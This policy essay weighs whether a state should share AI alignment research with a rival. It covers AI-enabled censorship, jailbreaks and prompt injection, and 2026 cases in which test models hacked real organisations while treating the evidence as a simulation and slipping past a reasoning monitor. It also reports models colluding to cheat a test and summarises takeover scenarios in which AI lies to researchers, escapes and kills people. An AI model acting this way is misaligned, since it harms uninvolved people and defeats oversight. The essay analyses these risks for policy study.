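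| Controls while the model runs | Hidden instructions and filters on what users see | Change the model's slant at once, delete an answer | Low to moderate | Superficial |

Ball and Hackemann found documented cases at every stage. Chinese companies filter their training data and compile lists of problematic keywords, and the party newspaper People's Daily has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because censors had already filtered the Chinese text they were trained on.

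To satisfy China's internet regulator after training a model, developers reportedly must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether its answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that it must decline to answer. About half of the second set concerns political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Some controls also act at run time. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-Large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

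Companies can do the same for their owners. After Elon Musk publicly objected to some answers from Grok, the model made by his company xAI, Grok's tone shifted towards his politics and it promoted claims about a white genocide in South Africa. Changes to its hidden instructions apparently caused this. One update, which told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", led it to praise Hitler.

The best measurements come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose results Remler reports. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so any bias had to be in the models themselves. It asked them 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and scored how far the answers reflected Chinese Communist Party talking points. On the questions in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3%, and a version released four months later scored 25.7%. Models from OpenAI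 and Anthropic scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

Scores jumped between two versions of one model, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested later, scored about 25%, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored about 14%. These results support a narrower claim than Remler's conclusion that each new and better Chinese model is more closely aligned with the party than the last.

None of this required outside help, because the basic methods are public and Chinese developers use them competently. Better alignment would still help a censor in two ways.

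The first is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic reports that CAISI found the later version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models. If similar techniques work on political questions, a Chinese user can sometimes get an honest answer out of a censored model. Ball and Hackemann describe the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get round internet censorship. Research that makes models harder to jailbreak would protect the public from people seeking help with weapons, but it would also take away this way round censorship.

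The other benefit is precision. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the party probably considers sensitive. Remler notes that some behaviour of this kind may be an accidental result of training. A government that wants both a loyal chatbot and reliable software would benefit from a way to instil loyalty without making the code less secure.

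Ball and Hackemann propose four remedies:

- Developers should disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors.
- Researchers should build standard tests for censorship and political bias that work without the developer's cooperation.
- Governments should prevent a few companies or countries from dominating the market, so that users can choose between models.
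- The public should learn how AI can be made to mislead, and researchers should discuss the possible misuse of their work honestly instead of adding a stock sentence to their papers.

These remedies suit democracies better than a rival dictatorship. A state that censors its AI will not open it to auditors, and China does not let its citizens choose American models. Anyone can still run independent tests on a model with published weights, but these tests mostly help foreign users, who can then avoid a biased model.

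Ball and Hackemann oppose ending alignment research. They cite suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and the help that unprotected models could give criminals and terrorists, and they expect alignment to become critical as AI acts with less supervision. They also consider the objection that their warning is exaggerated because a government can censor AI by banning it. China does ban foreign models, but a ban deprives a country of the technology, while alignment lets a government have a capable chatbot that keeps to the official line.

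### Power abroad

A government can also use obedient AI against other states, most immediately for hacking. In 2025 Anthropic found that a group, probably Chinese, had used its Claude models to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described the case to a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). The attackers linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job. Their techniques were old, but the AI could try a great many of them. Defenders usually rely on several layers of protection so that no single layer has to be perfect, but an attacker that never stops probing can find a way through all of them.

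Anthropic could watch these attackers and cut them off because they were using its computers, which would not have been possible if they had run a Chinese model on their own machines. Even so, Lohn judged in April 2026 that the danger AI added to Chinese hacking was so far "more hypothetical than realized". Two months later, Remler expected that Chinese models could start to speed up complex attacks substantially during 2026.

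The military uses are at an earlier stage. Anthropic writes that the Chinese army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of drones. Remler is more cautious. Procurement records suggest that parts of the army have begun to use commercial models for intelligence work. Using large models in weapons is still difficult because they need too much power to run on board, and a link to a distant data centre is too slow and can be jammed by an enemy. Remler expects early gains before and after strikes, in work such as choosing targets and assessing damage. Claude models reportedly helped the US military with such work in Iran in 2026, when it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

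In 2024 Aschenbrenner went much further, arguing that a lead in superintelligence would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no rival or coalition could resist its holder. He reasoned that billions of AI scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, could fit decades of military progress into a few years. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which he put the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, that a lead of months might be enough, and that even nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side.

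Two years later, Anthropic describes a less final contest, warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and a conclusive winner. Its essay sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip export controls and leads by 12 to 24 months, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the other, China is only a few months behind, puts AI to use faster and keeps a foothold in other countries' critical infrastructure. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls it recommends, so its forecast of their effects deserves some skepticism.

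These arguments are mostly about who is ahead, but they hold only if the AI is obedient. A billion AI scientists give a government a decisive advantage only if they work on what it asks for. Otherwise, any advantage they create belongs to the AI. A rival that trails by about three months, as China did in December 2026, would also have to overtake the leader, so alignment alone would not give it a decisive advantage.

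Alignment help might let a rival overtake the leading state. Aschenbrenner suggested that the leader might have to pause for something like six months during the most dangerous phase to make sure it can control its AI. Suppose it does so, then shares the resulting method with a rival that started three months behind and never paused. If the rival can apply the method at once, it ends up three months ahead because the leader spent time on alignment research that the rival didn't have to do. Under the sharing rule, the leader's lost months belong in K.

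### Whether alignment is itself an advantage

People who work on alignment disagree about whether it helps a country compete. Judd Rosenblatt of the American software company AE Studio thinks it does. His article *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (2025) disputes the "alignment tax", the belief that safety work makes a model less capable or delays it. His main evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed to make models less harmful and the leading companies adopted because it made models more useful.

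Rosenblatt also cites ten recent papers in which alignment-related techniques improved performance. In one, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions to maths problems instead of imitating right ones. With about 50,000 examples and an hour of training, the models matched others that had needed 140 times as much computing power. In another, a model solved more problems when prompted to check each step of its reasoning.

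Several of the ten are only loosely related to alignment in the narrow sense. A model that checks its arithmetic gets more sums right, but that is little evidence that it pursues the aims its makers intended. The list shows that some research called alignment improves AI, but not that methods for keeping a powerful system under control do.

In a Wall Street Journal op-ed reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025), Rosenblatt argues that the nation that learns to maintain alignment will have AI that fights for its interests "with mechanical precision". The op-ed adds that China's 2017 AI plan already links the controllability of AI to geopolitical power.

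*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues, by contrast, that states should publish their alignment methods while keeping their other AI research secret. It reasons that alignment methods only protect against loss of control and do not help anyone train a bigger model or win a war, so publishing them would make everyone safer without giving up any strategic advantage. The essay concedes that some methods, such as feedback from human raters, also improve capability. For these, it proposes leaving out the sensitive details or accepting a small loss. It ranks tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, monitoring systems and safety tests among the safest to publish.

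The essay's list of what dictators depend on counts against its claim. Soldiers with moral limits restrain a ruler, and replacing them with AI removes that restraint only if the AI obeys. A method that reliably prevents loss of control is therefore also what a dictator needs to replace the soldiers. The essay predicts that openness will reduce authoritarianism, mainly by exposing secret government AI programmes to public oversight. That might work in a country with a free press and a legislature that can demand answers, but it would do little to restrain a foreign dictatorship that downloaded the published methods.

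A weapon is also less useful if its owner can't trust it, however powerful it is. Suppose an AI carries out a military task as ordered 90% of the time, and that each success has a value of 1 and each failure, such as an attack on the wrong target, has a value of −10. The expected value of using it is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, so a sensible general would not use it. If alignment research raises its reliability to 99%, the expected value becomes 0.99 − 0.1, or 0.89, and the AI becomes worth using even though its raw abilities have not changed.

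CNAS makes the same point about real armed forces. Until recently AI was too weak for most military work, and as it improves, trust will become the main limit on its use. Armed forces restrict the data AI systems can use, give them no authority to act and keep people watching them. Lifting those restrictions would bring large advantages if commanders had confidence in the systems. CNAS expects the decisive edge to go to whoever can field AI they can rely on. Its examples of misplaced reliance involve an older technology, the Patriot air defence system. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot battery to miss an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft.

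Control therefore gives a government more power even when it doesn't make the AI more capable, and the claim that publishing alignment methods has no downside is wrong as a general rule. Rosenblatt is right that alignment is an advantage, though reliability is a better reason than higher math scores. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, another LessWrong post, points out that alignment research can also increase capability indirectly by making larger models more valuable economically, so that people build dangerous ones before anyone understands how to make them safe.

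The value of a particular method to a foreign army is harder to judge. CNAS notes that commercial developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work involves secrecy, deception and the authorised use of force. An army would therefore gain little from methods for teaching a model to be harmless, but more from methods for teaching it who may give which orders. It would also benefit from defences against hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an AI reads. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek models were twelve times as likely as American ones to follow such malicious instructions. A state that helped to fix this weakness would give up the chance to exploit it in a war.

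### The case for withholding

Few authors argue outright that a state should keep its alignment research from a rival, though this is the obvious conclusion for someone who fears that rival's obedient AI.

Remler's *Red Lines* comes close to proposing that alignment research be withheld from China. It describes advocates of safety cooperation with Beijing as wilfully ignorant of how the party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power, and it adds that the most effective policies reduce China's overall capacity to develop and use AI. Withholding alignment research would fit that description, because an army that does not trust its AI uses it less. But none of the report's six recommendations proposes this. They concern testing Chinese models, warning people about them and sharing information with allies.

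Aschenbrenner thought an international safety treaty was unrealistic in a close race and wanted American laboratories locked down against spies. He also proposed offering China a deal, including a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, once it was clear that the United States would win. Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Even Rosenblatt, who sees alignment as a competitive edge, wants government research programmes to share partial results openly.

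*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, warns that safety technology is frequently dual use, with both peaceful and military applications. But it also notes that a history of talks with the Soviet Union helped the sharing of warhead locks succeed, while a lack of earlier contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, although circumstances favoured it. RAND therefore suggests that some engagement on AI now would keep open the option of sharing later.

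*The Alignment Trap*, a LessWrong post, comes closest to arguing outright that a rival's controllable AI would be worse than its uncontrollable AI. It argues that aligned AI would remove the human limits on power. One commenter read it as concluding that alignment and safety research should stay private, and disagreed, arguing that more human control over AI is still better on balance. The post's argument is about powerful people in general, so it applies to one's own government as much as to a rival.

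The view that a state should withhold alignment research from a rival is attributed to hawks more often than hawks defend it. One reason may be that many of them already want to keep all advanced AI research secret, so they don't need a separate argument about alignment. Another may be that so much alignment research is public.

The full argument for withholding alignment research from a hostile power is roughly that a government that does not trust its most powerful AI will tightly restrict it, and the restrictions protect the government's neighbours and its own people. Alignment research would let the government lift those restrictions. Providing that research is therefore a form of military aid, and a state should not give it to a hostile power, just as it would not give that power missile guidance systems.

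The weakest assumption in the case for withholding AI control research from a rival is that a government that distrusts its AI will hold back from deploying it. CNAS reports that the US Department of Defense's January 2026 AI strategy accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. If the American armed forces are willing to deploy AI on those terms, a rival that believes it is behind may be too. Withholding the research would then leave the rival with the same weapons and less control over them. The case also depends on the rival being unable to get the research elsewhere, and on its AI failures not spreading to other countries.

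### What governments can do without better alignment

Much of the harm described here could happen without further progress in alignment. The table separates what governments can already do from what more reliable control would add.

| Use | With the alignment methods of 2026 | What better alignment would add |
|---|---|---|
| Censored chatbots | Already routine in China | Fewer jailbreaks and fewer side effects |
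| Spotting dissent | Already in use, with people checking the results | Fewer people needed to check |
| Hacking | Partly automated | Longer campaigns with less supervision |
| Choosing military targets | Already in use | Authority to act without human approval |
| Robot police and soldiers that replace people | Too unreliable | The main missing ingredient, besides the robots |
| Weapons research by superintelligence | Not yet possible | Assurance that the AI works for the government |

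An AI model doesn't have to be perfectly obedient to be useful for censorship. If it repeats the party line in most conversations, it does most of what the censor wants, and it doesn't matter much if a few determined users get past it. The Baidu-linked records that researchers at the China Media Project analysed suggest the same is true of surveillance. According to Remler, they contained prompts instructing an AI model to sort online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring", with military, social and political content as the highest priority. Current models are good at sorting text.

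Uses of this kind hardly affect the comparison between R and U, because most of the harm would occur whether or not the rival could control its newest system. A rival that lost control of that system would still have its older, obedient models, and could go on censoring and spying with them unless the escaped AI prevented it. An American government that refused to share alignment research to spare Chinese citizens from censorship would therefore achieve very little.

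The last two rows, replacing an army's soldiers with AI and running a research programme that could give its owner a decisive advantage, would need far more dependable AI than anyone has, including the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80% of some alignment evaluations, up from under 10% for the model before it. CNAS reports that models are more likely to behave well when they think someone is testing them. A government therefore cannot be sure that an army of machines that behaved well in tests would also do so in war.

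## How far the damage from a rival's uncontrollable AI would spread

In the sharing rule, U is the value to a state of a rival's uncontrolled AI. U depends mainly on g, the chance that the failure destroys everyone, and g depends on what the AI could do to people who tried to stop it. An AI that makes frequent mistakes mostly hurts its owner. One that breaks into foreign computers endangers others until somebody shuts it down, and one that can defeat every attempt to shut it down endangers everybody.

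### AI that is merely unreliable

Poor alignment will often produce nothing worse than an unreliable AI, which makes mistakes but does not work against the people who run it. They can switch it off, and it does not meet the definition of uncontrollable AI. Its mistakes might lead a factory to make faulty parts or a ministry to act on an invented statistic. A government that wants its rival to be weak has little reason to fix such mistakes.

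How much of the harm reaches other countries depends partly on what the AI does. If an AI that plans harvests fails, its own country runs short of grain, but if an AI that chooses targets fails, the harm falls on whoever it hits, as it did on the crews of the two allied aircraft that Patriot systems shot down in 2003. Because weapons and hacking tools are built for use against other countries, a rival's military AI could hurt foreigners by malfunctioning even if its civilian AI hurt only its own people.

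A model's mistakes also spread through the products built with it. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and foreign companies use them. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes insecure code, and those flaws can end up in the software of any company that uses it. If the American government got the unreliable Chinese AI it hoped for, some American software would become less reliable too.

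The worst thing an unreliable AI could do to other countries is start a war by mistake. Suppose a rival's early-warning AI reports incoming missiles that do not exist, and the generals retaliate. The AI would not need to be very capable to cause this, because the weapons already exist. Some people would probably survive such a war, so g might stay close to zero, but U would still be much lower than if the failure were harmless.

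### AI that acts on its own but can be stopped

A more capable AI might do things abroad that its makers neither ordered nor knew about, as several American models did in 2026 during tests of their hacking skills. As long as somebody can cut its connection or switch off its computers, the damage is limited to what it reaches before someone does so.

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for their developers, ran the tests, in which models had to retrieve information from a fictional company's computers. The models were supposed to be offline, but a mistake left some connected to the internet, and those models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic analysed its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) and *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company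 during testing* (Gold) describe Meta's case. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) and *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) describe Google's.

| Model | What it reached | How its developer judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 15 outside systems, which installed its malicious software, and a security company's database | Misaligned, and the most worrying of Anthropic's cases |
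| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | A company's user data, which it copied in bulk, and records, which it deleted | Reckless: it recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack |
| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Accounts at unrelated organisations | Biased in reading the evidence, but it stopped on realising they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Systems at outside organisations | Not yet studied in depth, apparently no worse than the others |
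| Muse Spark (Meta) | Another company's service | A testing error, which Meta was still investigating in August |
| Gemini (Google) | Protected systems at three companies | Not misalignment, and no damage done |

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet around them was a simulation. Anthropic then re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the record, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic revised its view, concluding that its models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been willing to do harm to finish the exercise.

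Google reached a milder verdict and noted that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Anthropic's internal model also stopped, but it went on attacking in most re-runs. Gemini's restraint would be weak evidence until it had been tested repeatedly in the same way.

The victims had nothing to do with the tests. Mythos 5 reached the most systems because it uploaded its software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers all over the world install most software written in the programming language Python. An AI in one country can therefore use PyPI to reach computers in another. A government that blocked all internet traffic from its rival would still be exposed if its own programmers installed a package the rival's AI had planted on PyPI.

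Stopping the models was easier than noticing what they were doing. The UK's AI Security Institute ran separate tests, with internet access deliberately switched on, and found that Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and organisations. One agent invented online identities to press a person into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, Ortutay reports. But Gemini's break-ins happened in May, and Irregular says the AI laboratories involved heard about the problem only in late July. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August at the earliest. A monitoring tool that Anthropic tested afterwards, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A rival government might therefore be able to stop its AI but not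 know that it needed to.

These incidents are poor evidence about AI takeover. The developers had removed the usual safeguards and told the models to hack something. According to Anthropic, each Claude model worked alone on its assigned exercise and never concealed its actions, and some tried to abandon the task. To take over, an AI would have to pursue an aim of its own, keep running where its makers could not reach it, and survive a worldwide effort to remove it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face came closer in one respect. Osmonbekov reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab...* (2026) that they used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge. But they were cooperating to cheat on a test. None of this shows whether g would be high or low for a much stronger system.

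A rival without good alignment research would probably have more break-ins of this kind, many of them in other countries. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks improved training, including more exercises aimed at alignment, explains at least part of the drop.

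### The argument that everyone is endangered

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the strongest case for a g close to 1 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

Their argument begins with training, which adjusts billions of numbers until a model's outputs are good. Nobody can tell from those numbers what aims the model has acquired. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts their comparison with evolution, which got people to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. People then invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. An AI might likewise acquire aims that produce what its makers want in training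 but something else once it has more power over its surroundings.

An AI that can complete long and difficult tasks must also be good at getting round obstacles, and people can be obstacles. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, and which would treat a person in its way much like a wall. Shutting the AI down or giving it a new goal would also keep the ball from reaching the top, so the AI would have a reason to prevent both, even without a survival instinct. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal. An AI that acquired enough of them could take over the land people need and ruin their lives without wishing them harm, as people do to orangutans.

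Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the AI would defeat humanity. It could start by paying or blackmailing people to act for it, hack critical infrastructure, and eventually control its own machines. They do not claim to know how it would win, just as a person can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable secretly copies itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Living far from the developer would protect nobody, because the AI would have a use for the whole planet.

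MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively soon. If g were that high, a state would have to be extremely hostile to its rival, or find helping it very costly, to prefer that the rival's AI be uncontrollable.

### Testing the steps

Much of the debate about this argument has no bearing on g, the chance of disaster once a rival has lost control of its AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of the book, asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before anyone built one. The difficulty of alignment affects how likely a rival is to lose control, but not g. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy can still think that a rival's failure would kill everyone.

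The other steps make different demands on the AI and on the world's defences:

| Step | Does it need superintelligence? | Does it need weak defences? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has aims its makers did not intend | No | No |
| It resists correction | No, but it has to plan well ahead | No |
| It escapes and gathers money, computers and helpers | Perhaps not, if it is an expert hacker and persuader | Yes |
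| It defeats humanity | Disputed | Yes, unless it is far ahead of every defender |
| It leaves nobody alive | No, if it has already won | No |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI only about as clever as a "moderately genius human" could defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without breaks. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI of human ability could do so if there were enough of it. He compares it to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

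A human-level AI depends far more on weak defences than a superintelligence does. Its advantage is that it can run many copies of itself, but every copy needs computer chips, which at first belong to somebody who can switch them off. It therefore has to steal or rent a lot of computing power before anyone works out what it is doing. A superintelligence might need less computing power, since it could find weaknesses that no defender knows about or design weapons that no defender has prepared for.

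Kraus suggests several obstacles that could stop even a superhuman AI. Companies could guard their models' weights more closely, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read a stronger system's memory and messages for signs of malice. Inventing microscopic self-replicating factories, as Sable does, might also take a long time, however clever the inventor.

Kraus finds the world around Sable implausible because the AI's developers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and intelligence agencies blame its attacks on human hackers. By September 2026 the real world was already more alert. Companies had disclosed their models' break-ins, and Anthropic had agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate its cases. But Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe.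 Months passed before anyone noticed the break-ins, which would have given the models a serious head start if they had been trying to hide.

Most of the defences Kraus lists are hard to apply to a rival, because a state can protect its own laboratories, power grid and model weights but not the rival's. The break-ins of 2026 became known because American companies and a British government institute searched their own records and published what they found. Fewer outsiders would be watching a secret military project in a rival state, and its government might hide an escape out of embarrassment or fear of attack. Other countries would then learn about the AI only when it reached them, and might mistake its actions for an attack that the rival had ordered.

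A state can estimate g by multiplying four probabilities: that the rival's failed AI is capable enough to threaten everyone, that it tries if it is capable, that it wins if it tries, and that its victory kills everyone. If each is 60%, g is about 13%, a little below the 16% at which the preference flips on niplav's values. At 70% each, g is 24%, and at 90% it is 66%. Moderate disagreement about each probability is therefore enough to reverse a government's preference. The models of 2026 are almost certainly not capable enough to threaten everyone, but g depends on the generation of AI and could rise quickly with the next.

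An AI might also win and keep people alive, as subjects or in some small part of the world. How bad that would be compared with rule by a rival regime is a separate question from how far the AI's power would reach.

### When a rival's failure could help its opponent

Kraus also thinks that billions of competent AI agents might exist by the time superintelligence arrives, and could help people resist a single system that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so the agents might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment may be enough to prevent that. Between rival states, the disagreement is about whether one of them controls an AI strong enough to hold off the other's.

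*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast in which both answers play out. An American company called OpenBrain automates its AI research in 2027, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's newest AI develops long-term aims of its own, and researchers catch it lying about work that could expose those aims. With China only a few months behind, OpenBrain must decide whether to keep going with it or return to a less capable model, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

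In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on, and the US government deploys the AI throughout its armed forces and policymaking. The AI cites competition with China to argue for its own wider deployment. The American and Chinese AIs then make a deal with each other that benefits neither country's people. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch misalignment as it appears. It produces a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI is also superintelligent by then, but it is misaligned, less capable and short of computing power. The United States offers it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation,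 and it accepts. China's government loses out because its AI has made a deal with the United States.

China's AI is misaligned in both endings, but the United States controls a stronger AI in one and has lost control of its own in the other. A state that is ahead and has solved alignment could therefore gain from its rival's failure. If China had controlled its superintelligence, the Americans in the story would have had to bargain with the Chinese government, which might have wanted far more than some distant stars.

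That is the best case for withholding alignment research, but the story makes it look easier to achieve than it would be. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The slowdown ending shows that a rival's failure could be harmless to its opponent, but not that this is likely. It also depends on the United States pausing to fix its AI without losing its lead, which is harder with a three-month lead than a one-year lead.

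Rival countries may also both lose control of their AI. They use similar training methods, learn from each other's published work and sometimes copy or steal each other's models, so whatever makes one country's AI uncontrollable may affect the other's. Suppose each country loses control in 30% of possible futures. If the failures are independent, the United States keeps control of its AI in 70% of the futures in which China loses control. But if both lose control in 20% of all futures, the United States keeps control in only a third of the futures in which China loses it. The resemblance among the break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models suggests that such overlap is a real possibility, although a single company's testing mistake connected all of those models to the internet.

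Even a state with the stronger AI would have to worry about what a rival's weaker AI could destroy. An AI that cannot win a war might still be able to release a pathogen, and it could demand large concessions in return for not doing so. If it expected its makers to replace it within months, it might act before it was sure of success. The deal in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 works because the Chinese AI wants something people can give up with little loss, and trusts the Americans to hand it over later.

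Only the country that is ahead could gain from its rival losing control of its AI. If China's AI is weaker, an American loss of control leaves China facing a misaligned AI stronger than any it has. Unless its enmity is extreme, the Chinese government should want American AI to be controllable, and would have reason to give the United States any alignment research that helped. The United States has more reason to hesitate to help China, but only if it is confident both that it will stay ahead and that it will still control its own AI if China loses control.

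## Whether permanent rule by a rival regime would be worse than rule by AI

A state with an enmity above 1 would rather see an AI disaster than its rival's success. The best reason for this preference is that a regime with obedient AI might never end. Twentieth-century dictatorships killed a great many people, but most of the countries they ruled outlived them. If AI made a dictatorship permanent, the harm might eventually be as great as that of an AI that ruled or destroyed humanity.

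### What ended past dictatorships

The economist Bryan Caplan considered how long the worst regimes could last in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake how people think and live, through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media and the economy. Such regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan asked whether that was inevitable or a matter of luck.

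Caplan thought it was mostly luck that past totalitarian regimes did not last. Nazi Germany had no serious opposition at home and fell only because it lost a war that a less aggressive Hitler could have avoided. Communist rule was at its most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. Both men stayed in power until they died, and change came with their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and three decades later Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms went further than he intended and brought down the state. Deng Xiaoping turned China towards the market soon after Mao's death. China remained a dictatorship, but in Caplan's terms it went from totalitarian to authoritarian.

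The successors softened mainly because free countries existed. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind its neighbours and may become easy to conquer. Caplan concluded that the most dangerous regime would be one that ruled the whole world. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

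Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one is left. He admitted that these numbers involved guesswork, but he thought the risk depended heavily on whether other countries exist. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could be paving the way for a greater one. A single authority with the power to prevent AI takeover everywhere would be an example.

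The present Chinese government doesn't fit this pattern well. Authoritarian regimes have lasted much longer than totalitarian ones. Caplan thinks this is because many of them keep their citizens reasonably prosperous, so seeing the outside world is only mildly demoralising. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might therefore rule for a long time without help from AI.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

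Caplan expected the danger to come from technology that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose sceptics within the party or drugs that keep a leader alive indefinitely. He thought better surveillance alone would add little, because these regimes were already stable as long as their leaders stayed committed.

AI could solve the problem more directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, could be used to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values. Institutions run by such AI could pursue those values competently for millions and perhaps trillions of years. This would be an extreme form of lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs becomes permanent or nearly so. A dying ruler would not have to trust a human heir, because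 copies of the same AI could keep carrying out the ruler's wishes.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime would find it much easier to secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones. It adds that advanced AI might let a government bind itself irrevocably, for example to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would ruin the government too. Other countries might not dare to attack a regime that had made such a commitment.

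| How a regime can end | Past example | What obedient AI could change | What might still end the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign conquest | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Stronger defences and more credible threats | A rival with better AI |
| A successor who wants change | The Soviet Union under Gorbachev | AI that keeps to the founder's aims, or a leader who does not age | A founder who has second thoughts, or instructions that do not fit a new situation |
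| Officials who lose faith | Communist elites who had seen the West | Fewer human officials | Leaders who can still see free countries |
| Enforcers who refuse orders | Moscow, August 1991 | Machines that obey | A fault, a hacker or a secret loyalty in the machines |

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the opposite prediction, that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that police cannot frighten software or make it confess, that software crosses borders easily, and that a regime's attempts to align AI with its own values will eventually fail. It adds that AI would put many citizens out of work and give them a reason to resent the government. The arguments about software depend on AI being hard to control. Unemployment would still cause resentment if AI were obedient, but a government with an army of obedient machines could survive a great deal of resentment.

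A human regime needs alignment to make its rule permanent, because if it loses control of the AI that is supposed to preserve it, the AI preserves its own aims instead. A state that shares alignment research might therefore give its rival the main thing the rival lacks for permanent rule. This is a more serious objection to sharing the research than the help it would give to censors.

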